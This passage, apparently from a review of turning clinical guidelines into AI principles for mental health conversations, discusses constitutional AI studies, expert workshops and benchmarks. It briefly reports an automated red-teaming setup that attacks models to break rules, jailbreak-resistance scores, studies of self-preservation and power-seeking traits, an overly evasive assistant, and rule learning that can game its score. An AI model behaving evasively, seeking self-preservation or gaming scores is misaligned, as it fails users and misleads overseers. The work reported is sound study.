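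The two results are compatible because one measures agreement with people's preferences and the other measures what changed after training. For example, the principle on caution with medical advice matched human choices only 51.3 per cent of the time, close to guessing, yet the trained model beat the original on it in 62 per cent of comparisons. The people in these datasets were not judging answers as clinicians, so a low match with their choices is a poor reason to drop a clinical principle.

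It makes sense to write a clinical rule so that it states both what to do and what to avoid, because the judge model can't use a prohibition alone to choose between two answers that both comply with it.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then reduced the 58 principles to 15. They linked principles that tended to favour the same answers, looked for clusters, and kept the principles that were not redundant, stayed reliably in one cluster and had strong links to the others. The shorter constitution worked about as well as the full one, and sometimes better. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards, the model trained on 15 principles scored 0.679, against 0.580 for the one trained on all 58 and 0.447 for the original model. It was slightly worse at handling requests for misuse, at 0.688 against 0.700.

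The method removed 43 principles, including the one on medical advice. This removal did no damage, since the model trained without that principle followed it just as well. But a clinical constitution may contain a principle about overdoses that matters in one conversation in a thousand, and the method might remove it because it would probably have weak links to the other principles. Developers could use the method to find duplicates and let clinicians decide what to delete.

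### Testing, editing and retesting

Lyu and colleagues do not explain what their review involved. At a minimum, the developer needs test conversations in which the rule should apply, others in which it should not, and some close to the boundary. The model answers each one several times, because its answers vary. For each failure, the developer works out whether the fault is in the trigger, the action or the exceptions, changes that part, and runs the whole set again in case the change has broken something else. The developer also tests the rule on a separate set of conversations, which nobody consults while editing, to check whether it works beyond the cases used to revise it. Clinicians can do the editing themselves, as the experts in Feng and colleagues' workshops did.

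Models can help find failures. In Wang and colleagues' system, a planner chooses a strategy for getting a model to break a rule, an attacker writes the messages, and a defender answers them. A judge model checks each answer for a violation, for up to five turns. When it finds one, the system stores the exchange, and the attacker and defender swap roles. Someone in distress doesn't write like an attacker, so a developer would also need to test with ordinary messages.

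Thareja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *MAC*, automated the editing as well. Their main task was to mark private information in legal, financial and medical documents in which people had already marked the correct passages. MAC starts with no rules. Four agents, each a language model with its own instructions, build them up:

1. The annotator applies the current rules to a batch of eight documents. A program lists the private passages it missed and the ones it marked wrongly.
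2. The decision agent studies these errors and chooses whether to add, edit or remove a rule.
3. If a rule is to be added, the creator drafts it. If one needs changing, the editor rewrites it.
4. The annotator repeats the batch with the new set of rules. MAC keeps the change if the score improves. If not, it tries again a fixed number of times and then goes back to the old rules.

MAC also regularly tests the rules on 16 separate documents and keeps the version that does best. The final rules are short and readable, and each set has nine on average. Under one rule, the annotator marks specific types of heart failure in a patient's history as private, but not general mentions of a condition.

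The results below are F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of marked passages that were correct with the share of private passages found. All the prompt-writing methods used a model with 14 billion parameters.

| Documents | MAC | Best rival prompt-writing method | Best ready-made tagging tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 67.3 | 50.1 | 57.3 |
| Financial | 45.5 | 28.8 | 44.7 |
| Medical | 26.7 | 20.6 | 12.0 |

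With the smallest model, MAC scored 9.7 on the medical documents, while a rival method scored 16.5. Thareja and colleagues suspect that the small decision agent could not interpret errors across 49 types of private information. They also tried MAC on tool calling, where a model turns a request into commands for other software. MAC raised accuracy from 82 to 87.5 per cent, while the best rival reached 86.

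Each test set had only 16 documents, and the scores varied considerably. In a later experiment on adding examples to the prompt, the score for medical documents with no examples added was about 16, compared with 26.7 earlier. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, although the advantage on legal documents is large.

MAC learns from labelled examples and does not use a guideline. That suits work on private information, where the labels define the right answer. For replies to someone who has self-harmed, clinicians would have to label the conversations first, and they would sometimes disagree. Thareja and colleagues warn that if the score does not reflect the real aim, MAC may learn rules that raise the score without improving the work. For example, a score that counted crisis line numbers would reward a rule to give one in every reply. A developer could still use MAC's agents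 to propose edits, as long as a person compared each edit with the source passage before accepting it.

### A worked example: risk assessment after self-harm

Section 1.6 of NICE's self-harm guideline has six recommendations about assessing risk.

| Number | Recommendation in brief | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6.1 | Do not use tools and scales to predict suicide or repeated self-harm | Principle |
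| 1.6.2 | Do not use them to decide who gets treatment or who is discharged | Principle, without discharge |
| 1.6.3 | Do not sort people into low, medium or high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm | Principle, merged with 1.6.1 |
| 1.6.4 | Do not use those categories to decide on treatment or discharge | Principle, merged with 1.6.2 |
| 1.6.5 | Focus on the person's needs and how to support their safety | Principle |
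| 1.6.6 | Mental health professionals should include a risk formulation in every psychosocial assessment | Dropped |

A risk formulation is an account of the person's risks, strengths and difficulties that guides their care. NICE assigns it to mental health professionals as part of a full assessment, so it does not transfer to a chatbot. The guideline applies to staff in all sectors unless a recommendation is limited to a particular group, and the four prohibitions are not limited in this way.

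The reasons come from NICE's *Evidence review for risk assessment and formulation* (2022). The committee believed that the tools predict poorly and that services use them to withhold care. It also thought that a label such as "low risk" makes risk look fixed, so staff may miss new dangers. The review was meant to cover tools based on machine learning and AI as well as paper questionnaires, but it included only two studies. Both compared assessments by different kinds of staff, and neither met the review's own criteria. The committee based most of the recommendations on its members' experience.

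Seyedsalehi and Fazel, in *Clinical guidelines on self-harm and suicide prevention*, argue that limitations in the review left it with very little evidence, and that NICE still drew definitive conclusions. Some evidence from outside the review supports the claim that risk assessment tools predict poorly. The University of Manchester's *Risk assessment scales, categories and tools should not be used to predict suicide risk* summarises research on patients who had self-harmed, in which most scales did no better than the ratings of clinicians or of the patients themselves. The developer should therefore record that the recommendation is firm but the evidence for it is disputed.

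A first draft of the rule might be "If a user mentions self-harm, do not assess their risk. Respond with compassion and ask what support they need." It is short and sounds faithful to NICE. The four conversations below are invented, and the results come from reading the draft literally, not from running a model. A real test would need far more conversations.

| Conversation | What the draft leads to | Result |
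|---|---|---|
| A man cut his arm an hour ago. It is still bleeding, and he doesn't trust himself tonight. | The model is kind but does not ask about the bleeding or whether he is in danger, since both could count as assessing risk. | Fails |
| A woman who hurt herself last month scored "low risk" on an online quiz. She asks if she can cancel her appointment. | The model declines to discuss her risk and asks what support she needs. She may still rely on the score. | Fails |
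| A nursing student asks how a scale for predicting repeated self-harm works and why NICE advises against it. | The model offers her emotional support and avoids the question. | Fails |
| Someone hurt themselves last week. The wound is treated and they are safe, but they feel ashamed and want to talk. | The model responds with compassion and asks what would help. | Passes |

The most serious fault, seen in the man's conversation, is that "assess their risk" is ambiguous. It can mean predicting what someone will do, which NICE advises against, or finding out how badly hurt and distressed they are and whether they are in danger now, which NICE asks even non-health professionals to do (recommendation 1.8.2). In the woman's case, the draft has no instruction for handling a score that comes from somewhere else. In the student's case, the draft fails because its trigger is too broad.

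A revision could tell the model to ask about injury, distress and danger whenever someone says they have harmed themselves, to avoid scores and predictions, and to explain risk scales to anyone who asks about them as a subject. It would also need a sentence about scores from elsewhere. This fixes the three failures but spoils the conversation that passed, because the person who feels ashamed now has to answer questions about a wound they have just described. One more clause solves that, giving this principle:

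> When someone says they have harmed themselves, find out how serious the injury is, how distressed they are and whether they are in danger now, unless they have already made this clear. Help them get urgent care if they need it. Otherwise, respond with compassion to what they want to talk about. Do not score them, call them low, medium or high risk, or predict whether they will harm themselves again. Do not use a risk score from any source to decide how much help to offer. If they think a low score means they can go without care, explain that a score cannot show that. If someone asks about risk scales as a subject, you may explain how they work.

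The principle is more than five times as long as the draft. For a judge model, the developer would probably split it into separate comparisons, such as "Choose the response that finds out whether the person is in danger now, if they have not already said" and "Choose the response that does not rate or predict the person's risk".

It also applies only to what the model writes. A company might still use a separate questionnaire to decide how much help each user gets, as could happen under California's law, so the developer should record that the company is responsible for avoiding this.

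## What happens when clinicians and lawyers write the rules?

Experts can also write the principles themselves, so nobody has to guess what a guideline meant. OpenAI tried this in 19 online workshops between January and April 2024 with nine mental health experts from the United States, eight of whom had doctorates in clinical psychology. Feng and colleagues observed and helped run the workshops, then built PolicyPad, a drafting tool meant to fix the problems they had seen.

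### Nineteen workshops

In the earlier sessions, the experts mostly sorted example user messages into a taxonomy of labelled categories. They debated what to call each category and when to split or merge categories. Later they drafted rules, reviewed them in a shared spreadsheet and voted on them. One rule barred the model from playing down a user's feelings. Therapists sometimes play down feelings to good effect, but one expert thought a model would struggle to tell when this was appropriate, so the group deliberately asked the model to do less than a therapist would.

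The experts couldn't check whether that rule worked, because they had no model that followed their rules. They could have tried the rules on a public chatbot, but Feng and colleagues saw no one do so, perhaps because the experts were busy or didn't know how to give a chatbot custom instructions. One expert worried that a sensible-looking rule "may have an unanticipated consequence you don't realize".

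Wording also took a lot of time. *Policy Prototyping for LLMs* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same workshops, quotes an expert who was grouping the rules under themes and said that wording the themes "was taking up the bulk of our time". Others wanted to say what a good answer needed and leave the phrasing to someone else. The facilitators agreed that a language model could refine the wording later. That is reasonable for headings but riskier for rules, since a model editing the text could easily change NICE's "consider" to "offer". The experts would at least need to approve the final sentences.

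Discussions went better when the experts had an example conversation to read. After reading one in which a user mentioned dark thoughts, an expert wanted the model to ask how severe the thoughts were, how long they had lasted and what support the person had. Another suggested asking how much the person could pay for therapy, so that the model could point them to services they could afford.

### Testing rules while writing them

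PolicyPad puts the rules and the model on the same screen.

1. The group writes its rules in a shared document, which the tool gives to a model as a system prompt.
2. Each member tests the model privately in a sidebar that contains example conversations. They can regenerate its last answer or continue the conversation.
3. If someone finds a poor answer, they can bring it into the shared document, where the group rewrites it. A second model then suggests a rule that would lead to the improved answer.
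4. When the group saves a version, the tool regenerates the latest answer in every example and checks the rules against criteria such as clear wording.

The third step builds on two earlier tools. ConstitutionMaker turned a user's criticisms of a chatbot's answers into principles for personalising the chatbot. Roleplay-doh did the same with experts' criticisms of a model that played a patient.

Feng and colleagues tested PolicyPad with ten mental health experts and twelve legal experts, in eight groups of two to four. Each group spent 25 minutes writing rules with PolicyPad and 25 minutes with a simpler version, which had the shared document and the model but lacked the built-in examples, criteria and suggested rules. One task was about tone and the other about firm limits on the model's behaviour.

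| | PolicyPad | Simpler version |
|---|---|---|
| Novel statements | 40 | 10 |
| Share of all statements | 51.9% | 18.2% |
| Peers' rating of whether the rules covered important considerations, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Peers' agreement with the rules, out of 5 | 4 | 4 |

The groups also wrote more statements with PolicyPad, about 77 compared with 55 without it, based on the percentages. A statement counted as novel if it added something beyond OpenAI's and Anthropic's published principles and those from an earlier study with legal experts. A language model made the first selection, and two of the researchers judged what remained. Their initial agreement was only moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.41, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled most of their differences by discussion and counted the two unresolved statements as not novel.

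The advantage is large, but it may not come entirely from the experts' own ideas. They accepted every rule that PolicyPad suggested, and one said the suggestions were useful even when they "weren't necessarily dead on". A model may therefore have drafted some of the 40 novel statements. The PolicyPad demonstration also lasted ten minutes longer, giving people more time to try things out, and five of the mental health experts had helped to design the tool. Experts from other groups rated the finished rules and showed no significant preference for either set. With so few raters, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality, but it gives no evidence that the more novel rules were better.

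### What the experts added

A statement could count as novel even if every therapist learns it in training, and many of the additions were ordinary professional practice that the companies had not written down. The comparison used Anthropic's 2023 constitution and an April 2025 version of OpenAI's specification, and both companies have since revised their documents.

Some of the new statements specified when the model should hand over to a human. One mental health group allowed the model to offer empathy and reassurance but wanted a therapist to take over once the conversation called for a behavioural treatment. One example was exposure and response prevention, in which people with obsessive-compulsive disorder face a feared situation without performing their usual ritual. This is much more specific than "suggest professional help where appropriate" because it names what the model should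 leave to a therapist.

Other statements set out procedures. Two groups described how to use motivational interviewing, a counselling method that helps people find their own reasons to change, and said not to use it when someone was at high risk. One group wanted the model to explain the limits of confidentiality and then ask whether the user had questions about them.

The experts also wanted the model to gather more information before helping. One mental health group listed how the person had dealt with the problem before, how long it had lasted and how distressing it was. A legal group told the model not to help if it could not find out essential details such as the date and place of an offence and the person's current legal status. That rule could harm someone whose brother has just been arrested. They may know none of these details but still need to hear that he should ask for a lawyer.

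The mental health rules have similar gaps. One requires the model to provide crisis services "succinctly and without much additional text" when a user is highly distressed. This suits someone in immediate danger who can't take in a long answer, but someone who has hurt themselves and doesn't want another phone number would get little else. PolicyPad can expose this gap only if one of its examples includes such a person, and each group started with five examples per task.

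### OpenAI's work with 170 clinicians

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a much larger effort. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed to an update of ChatGPT's default model in October 2025. OpenAI followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the possible harms.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
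3. Ask outside experts to review the definitions and policies.
4. Train the model and change the product to reduce the harms.
5. Keep measuring, and make further changes where necessary.

The definitions are taxonomies that go beyond the category labels from the workshops, describing in detail what a sensitive conversation looks like and how the model should and should not respond. Clinicians reviewed the approach, wrote ideal answers and rated different models' answers. The post summarises the taxonomies without reproducing them, so an outside clinician can't compare them line by line with a guideline.

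OpenAI used automated grading to compare the October model with the August version of GPT-5. Separately, clinicians compared the October model with the older GPT-4o.

| Subject | Automated score, August | Automated score, October | Reduction in undesired answers compared with GPT-4o, judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77% | 91% | 52% |
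| Emotional reliance on the model | 50% | 97% | 42% |

OpenAI built the tests to be difficult. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the new ones use cases that existing models were not yet answering ideally, which lowers the August score. Some of the gain could come from chance, because a model's answers vary and even the old model might do better on a second attempt at questions it had failed.

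The two documents also give different descriptions of what seem to be the same scores. The post says that 92 per cent of answers about severe symptoms comply with the company's "desired behaviors". The addendum gives 0.926 for mental health and defines the measure as the absence of content that OpenAI's policy disallows. An answer can contain no disallowed content and still fail to address how frightened someone is.

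The clinicians' ratings are a more independent check, though OpenAI reports them only as relative reductions in undesirable answers. If 40 per cent of GPT-4o's answers were undesirable, a 39 per cent reduction would still leave about 24 per cent undesirable.

These scores measure how well answers match a description of good answers that OpenAI wrote with clinicians' help, not what happens to patients. If the description is wrong on some point, a model that learns the mistake gets a higher score. To find out whether people fare better, researchers would have to follow users and record, for example, whether they reached care or harmed themselves again. Even a small effect on outcomes, good or bad, would matter because so many people are involved. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *An update on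 our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users, so the same share would be about 1.35 million people a week.

### Danger that builds up over time

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) addresses requests that look harmless on their own. Someone might say in one conversation that they can't go on, and later ask an ordinary-sounding question about their medication. To connect the two, a specially trained model writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. Clinicians helped to decide when the system should write a note, how much earlier conversation it should consider and for how long. NICE's guideline does not cover these questions.

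In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, safe responses improved by 50 per cent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the gains were 39 and 52 per cent respectively. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50 per cent improvement could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent or from 60 to 90. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some probably contained errors, which can affect later conversations. Like a risk label, a summary of a crisis could also make the danger look permanent. Deleting the summaries after a limited time reduces this risk.

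### One principle, several expert opinions

When OpenAI's clinicians judged whether answers were desirable, they agreed with each other 71 to 77 per cent of the time. If each clinician approved 70 per cent of answers at random, two of them would still agree 58 per cent of the time. On that assumption, 74 per cent agreement corresponds to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.38.

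Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, measured how much three psychiatrists agreed when scoring AI answers. The psychiatrists practised with a shared rubric for 90 minutes, then each scored 360 answers from four models on eight qualities, such as empathy and possible harm. The intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. Researchers usually consider anything below 0.40 poor reliability.

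This statistic can also be low when the answers are very similar, but the individual scores show that the psychiatrists really did disagree. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 out of 5 for how clear the model was about its limits. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews, the psychiatrists described different approaches, which put safety, engagement with the patient or cultural context first. They disagreed more over suicide and self-harm than over attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, but only by about a tenth of a point on the five-point scale. Three people are too few to show how common each approach is, but their scores do show that training and a shared rubric may not produce agreement.

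Two psychiatrists could disagree about how a model should answer the late-night message about self-harm. One might want a crisis line in the first sentence. The other might want the model to ask about the injury and respond to the shame first, because another phone number might end the conversation. If they score an answer 4 and 2, the average of 3 reflects neither view. Asking them to choose between two answers, as the judge model does in constitutional AI, would remove differences in how strictly they score but not this difference in priorities.

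A clinician and a lawyer could both sign a principle such as "offer crisis resources at an appropriate moment", but that would leave the timing to the judge model. Groups may be especially likely to settle on vague wording when their members want to be polite. Feng and colleagues noticed that participants in the PolicyPad trial rarely challenged each other, possibly out of diplomacy. Disagreements were easier to see between groups. For example, some mental health experts wanted fairly generic replies until the model had assessed the user, while others wanted how much empathy it showed to depend on how much distress the user expressed.

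Some disagreements disappear when the case is more detailed. Feng and colleagues suggest holding further sessions with examples written to test a disputed point. The two psychiatrists might agree to give the number first if the person is in danger now, and to talk first if the person is safe and the wound is treated. The principle can then state both conditions.

If they still disagree, someone has to choose. Jafari and colleagues recommend training methods that preserve disagreement among experts instead of averaging it away, but the model still has to give each person a single reply. When there is no immediate danger, it could ask whether the person would rather talk first or hear about services. This lets the person choose, which fits NICE's advice to consider their preferences. For other disputes, the developer can adopt one view and record the other and its reasons, so that a later reviewer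 can reopen the question.

### A safety rating from zero to ten

One expert in the 2024 workshops suggested that, for users who can't quickly reach a professional, the model provide resources and perhaps ask, on a scale of zero to ten, "how safe are you feeling right now?" NICE objects to using scales for prediction or for deciding who gets treatment, but not to asking about distress and immediate danger. Whether the rating conflicts with NICE's advice therefore depends on how the model uses the number.

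| What the model does with the rating | Does it fit NICE's advice? |
|---|---|
| Asks what lies behind the number and what would help the person feel safer | Yes. It is a way of finding out about distress and immediate danger |
| Treats a falling number as one sign that distress is rising, and asks more | Yes, if the number does not decide the matter alone. NICE tells primary care staff to prioritise referral when distress is rising |
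| Labels anyone below 4 "high risk" | No. It sorts people into risk levels in order to predict what they will do |
| Offers support only to people below 4 | No. It uses a scale to decide who gets help |

The expert's proposal appears to belong in the first row, since the model would provide resources anyway. But a developer who summarised it as "use a 0–10 risk scale" could easily end up in one of the last two rows. The 2024 paper, which could not reveal that the workshops were about mental health, had already replaced part of the expert's remark with "[urgency]". An urgency rating sounds like a way of deciding whom to help first, whereas the original question was about how someone feels.

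Even when it is acceptable to ask someone how safe they feel, the answer can mislead. Someone who is ashamed might type "8" to avoid further questions, so a reassuring number should not outweigh a message that describes a bleeding wound. A self-harm principle that already forbids using scores to decide how much help to offer would need only one more sentence: "You may ask how safe the person feels, in words or as a number, but respond to everything they have told you."

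## Do principles drawn from guidelines work better than general ones?

A fair test would train two copies of the same model, one on principles from a clinical guideline and the other on general principles, and have clinicians score the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. The closest experiments each omit part of this test. They suggest that specific principles help small models, and help with behaviour that a general principle doesn't imply. The evidence that the principles need to come from a guideline is much weaker.

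### How far one general principle goes

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model needs a long list of principles. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five worrying traits, such as stating a desire for power or for self-preservation. Their general one had nine versions of roughly the same instruction, to prefer the answer that is best for humanity. A judge model used each constitution to label the same pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a preference model on each set of labels. Only the constitutions differed, so any gap between the two preference models came from them.

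The researchers then showed both preference models questions with one harmless and one risky answer, about 1,000 for each of nine traits. On some traits, the general constitution did nearly as well as the specific one. It did poorly on claims to a personal identity, where its model favoured the harmless answer nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suspect that this trait is only weakly connected to the good of humanity.

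Many clinical recommendations are only loosely connected to general principles. "Do what's best for humanity" doesn't imply that a model should avoid calling someone "low risk" after self-harm. A large model's training data may include NICE's guideline, but it probably also includes many texts that recommend risk scales, and the general principle gives the model no reason to prefer one over the other.

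The general constitution also worked on these traits only in the largest of the five models tested, which ranged from 6.4 billion to 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The specific constitution worked much better at that size too, but it could already handle the simpler traits at 52 billion. Models have improved a great deal since 2023, so a current model might need far fewer parameters.

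The general constitution did better on ordinary harm, such as toxic or illegal advice. Its preference model outperformed one trained on human judgments of harm, even though its training questions were about traits such as power-seeking. Kundu and colleagues then trained full assistants. Crowdworkers rated the one that combined the general constitution with human judgments of helpfulness about as helpful as an assistant trained on Anthropic's 2022 principles, and nearly as harmless.

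Without the helpfulness data, the assistant became evasive. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it replied that such questions were beyond it and recommended "trusted human experts". The person who has hurt themselves and doesn't want another phone number would get very little from this assistant. On an automated measure of harmful content, it scored as the most harmless of the three assistants, but crowdworkers, who were told to mark down evasion, came to rate it as less harmless late in training.

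Kundu and colleagues see a "potentially huge problem" in letting the model decide what the principle means, because the model's interpretation will depend on the culture, language and period of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a later commentary, notes that the resulting bias may be hard for a developer to detect before release. Different judge models may also interpret the principle differently, as He and colleagues found with a similar requirement.

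Explaining a principle may matter as much as making it specific. *SIGMA* (2026) compared several versions of a model spec (a developer's document on how its model should behave) by using each to generate training answers. Rule-based and value-based versions reduced misaligned behaviour about equally, while a version with only the principles' titles reduced it less. A version limited to safety reduced it most, but the model's score on harmless tasks fell from 76.6 to 66.8.

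### A small model trained for mental health

Lyu and colleagues, at the University of California, Irvine, compared specific and vague principles directly in mental health. They took the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta, and trained one copy on their four specific principles and another on the four vague counterparts. The training followed the two stages of constitutional AI and used queries from 5,000 rows of MentalChat16K, a dataset of mental health conversations. Each copy acted as its own judge model when comparing answers.

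For comparison, the researchers used the same model and a version with 3 billion parameters, both without this training. They later trained another copy using the specific principles on self-care and tone, but the vague ones on professional help and crisis resources.

Each model answered 100 queries about subjects such as depression, anxiety and crises. Health experts supplied ideal answers for reference, and trained evaluators scored the models' answers from 1 to 10 on five criteria.

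| Criterion | 1B, no principles | 1B, vague | 1B, half-vague | 1B, specific | 3B, no principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following practice guidelines | 4.41 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.47 | 5.67 |
| Identifying health risks | 3.84 | 4.96 | 5.25 | 6.18 | 5.41 |
| Responding in critical situations | 1.06 | 1.78 | 1.25 | 2.69 | 2.02 |
| Providing crisis resources | 1.13 | 1.58 | 2.23 | 2.91 | 1.86 |
| Empowering the user | 3.31 | 4.47 | 4.86 | 5.85 | 4.96 |
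| Total out of 50 | 13.74 | 18.29 | 19.45 | 24.08 | 19.92 |

The copy trained on the specific principles had a total score 5.79 points (31.7 per cent) higher than the copy trained on the vague ones. The comparison isolates the effect of the principles reasonably well, because both copies had the same starting model, data and procedure. Most of the gain depended on the principles about professional help and crisis resources, since making those two vague again removed 4.63 of the 5.79 points.

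### What the Irvine scores can support

Lyu and colleagues also conclude that good principles can matter more than model size, because the small model with specific principles beat the larger one. But the larger model was not trained on the 5,000 conversations, so the small one may have won partly because of its training on mental health material. That training alone was not enough, since the small model with vague principles had it too and still scored below the larger model. To compare principles with size, the researchers would have to give the larger, 3-billion-parameter model the same training. Jin, Ying and colleagues report a similar result in *A Human-Centric Pipeline for Aligning Large Language Models with Chinese Medical Ethics*, in which a 7-billion-parameter model outperformed notably larger ones after specialised training. That result also favours specialised training but does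 not isolate the effect of the principles' wording.

Even with specific principles, the model's crisis scores were worrying. It scored only 2.69 for responding in critical situations and 2.91 for providing resources, although one of its principles named a crisis line. The paper describes the first score as an improvement of 153.8 per cent, but the score started at 1.06 on a scale whose lowest mark is 1, so almost any gain would be large as a percentage. The paper doesn't explain how the evaluators applied these two criteria to queries that involved no crisis. A model with these scores should not be answering people in danger, unless the evaluators gave low marks whenever an answer lacked crisis resources and the averages therefore understate how well it did in real crises.

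The half-vague copy's results are hard to explain. If specific wording helps, this copy should score between the other two, but in critical situations it scored 1.25, below the fully vague copy's 1.78. The principles on self-care and tone may have led it to give soothing answers when it needed to act, or the difference may be due to chance. It also scored 2.23 for providing resources, about halfway between the vague and specific scores, which is odd because its principle about crisis resources was the vague one.

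Lyu and colleagues give no margins of error, so readers have to guess which differences are reliable. If marks on one criterion had a standard deviation of 2 points across the 100 queries, the standard error of a difference between two copies would be about 0.28. The half-vague copy's shortfall of 0.53 would be just under two standard errors and could easily be chance. The gain of 0.91 from vague to specific principles on the same criterion would be more than three standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. But this calculation covers only the choice of queries. Training the same model twice can also give different results, and the paper reports one set of scores for each copy. It doesn't report how many evaluators there were, how often they agreed, or whether they knew which model had written an answer.

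The scoring also favours the specific principles, because one of them is to include crisis resources and responses that do so score higher on one of the criteria. The result shows that training made the model somewhat more likely to follow its principles. It is weaker evidence of better care, since a response could also score higher on that criterion for giving a crisis line number to someone who has just said they don't want one.

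Kundu and colleagues' results also suggest that vague principles would do worst with a model as small as 1 billion parameters. Such a model may be unable to work out that "ensure access to critical resources" means offering a crisis line, whereas a much larger model probably can. The vague principles resemble the bare titles in *SIGMA*, so they may have done badly partly because they explained nothing.

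Lyu and colleagues drew their principles from reviews of language models, so their experiment compares precise wording with vague wording. To test whether guidelines help, they would have needed a third set of equally precise principles, written by someone who had not read any guidelines.

### Professional texts as system prompts

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedConstBench*, did use professional texts, though in system prompts and not in training. They tested three constitutions:

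- The AMA prompt draws on the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics and puts the patient's welfare first.
- The WHO prompt draws on the World Health Organization's guidance on AI for health and stresses patients' autonomy and fair access to care.
- The "do no harm" prompt is a simple safety instruction that gives priority to avoiding risk.

A fourth prompt was just a request for a helpful assistant, with no ethical content. The paper summarises each prompt in a line without quoting it, so readers can't tell how much the prompts differ in length or detail.

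Ten open models, with between 7 billion and 34 billion parameters, answered 400 questions from an existing ethics benchmark, MedEthicsQA, and 400 new clinical dilemmas. Claude wrote the dilemmas from real cases in ethics textbooks, and people then checked and filtered them. The scoring used four principles of biomedical ethics: autonomy, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and justice. Each principle had three criteria, such as whether the answer identified potential harms. The nine models that had not written an answer scored it 0, 1 or 2 on each of the twelve criteria. The average scores for the ten models on the dilemmas were:

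| Prompt | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constitution | 1.64 | 1.77 | 1.89 | 1.36 | 1.66 |
| AMA | 1.73 | 1.79 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 1.72 |
| WHO | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 1.73 |
| Do no harm | 1.58 | 1.80 | 1.88 | 1.33 | 1.65 |

The WHO prompt was best for eight of the ten models on the dilemmas and for seven on MedEthicsQA. This is surprising because governance guidance gives a model little help in answering a message. The scoring criteria probably explain much of the result because, as in the Irvine experiment, they overlap with the prompt. They reward respect for the patient's choices and attention to fair access, the two things this prompt stresses. One of the justice criteria rewards attention to economic and geographical limits, so a model could score well by adding a sentence about cost even when cost doesn't matter to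 the patient.

The do-no-harm prompt slightly raised the score for avoiding harm but lowered the scores for autonomy and justice. Yang and colleagues cite Omar's *LLMs Can Do Medical Harm* as the prompt's source. In that study, models read short hospital scenarios and chose between two safe and two unsafe actions, sometimes under pressure such as an order from a senior doctor. Some runs added one of three safety prompts, telling the model to follow policy, reduce immediate risk or verify instructions. Under a senior doctor's order, the models chose an unsafe action 11.5 per cent of the time without a safety prompt and 7.5 per cent with one. A general safety prompt can therefore help a model resist a bad order, even if it adds little when a patient's wishes conflict with caution.

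### When a good prompt makes a model worse

The WHO prompt had a very different effect on Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. Its overall score on the dilemmas fell from 1.57 to 1.25, and it did worse on all four principles, including the two that the prompt emphasises. On MedEthicsQA, the same prompt raised the model's score slightly, from 1.70 to 1.72.

Yang and colleagues don't explain the fall. The prompt may have made the model refuse some dilemmas or answer them with almost nothing, rather than misunderstand medical ethics. If a fifth of its answers had scored zero and the rest had stayed at the old average, the overall score would have been 1.26, and the scores for the four principles would also have been close to the actual ones. Reading the lowest-scoring answers would be a quick way to check this.

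To avoid such failures, Yang and colleagues propose choosing a prompt separately for each model:

1. Score the model on every principle without a constitution and with each of the three.
2. Reject any constitution that lowers a principle by more than 0.1.
3. From those that remain, including no constitution at all, choose the one with the highest score on whichever principle the developer cares about most.

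For Llama-3-8B, the changes on the dilemmas were:

| Constitution | Autonomy | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Justice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMA | +0.16 | +0.06 | +0.13 | +0.07 | Kept |
| WHO | −0.26 | −0.35 | −0.41 | −0.26 | Rejected |
| Do no harm | −0.20 | −0.03 | −0.08 | −0.17 | Rejected |

The method therefore chooses the AMA prompt for this model. Across the ten models, the method gives an average score of 1.77 and a lowest score of 1.67. Using the WHO prompt for every model gives an average of 1.73 and a lowest score of 1.25.

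Yang and colleagues emphasise that their method matched the best possible choice for each model, but this was almost guaranteed because the method chose from the same scores that defined the best choice. It also picked the best prompt for each of three other models. However, the WHO prompt was best or joint best for all three, so a developer who always used it would have done just as well. None of the three was like Llama-3-8B, so the test could not show whether the method would detect such a failure in a new model.

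A trial with 30 dilemmas led to the same choice as all 400 about 90 per cent of the time, and the worst mistake lowered the overall score by only 0.018. This makes it practical to retest a constitution whenever the underlying model changes.

The 0.1 limit could still allow serious failures. A principle's average would fall by exactly 0.1 if one answer in twenty dropped from full marks to zero, and the constitution would still pass even if those answers were the ones about overdoses.

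### How far to trust the judges

The judge models agreed with one another fairly well, with an average weighted kappa of 0.67. They agreed least on justice, the principle that changed most. Three people also scored 100 answers. The panel's scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the average of these people's scores, compared with 0.59 for a single judge model and 0.79 between the people. This is good evidence for using a panel instead of one judge. The paper doesn't report whether the three people were clinicians. Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists agreed poorly with one another on a different rubric.

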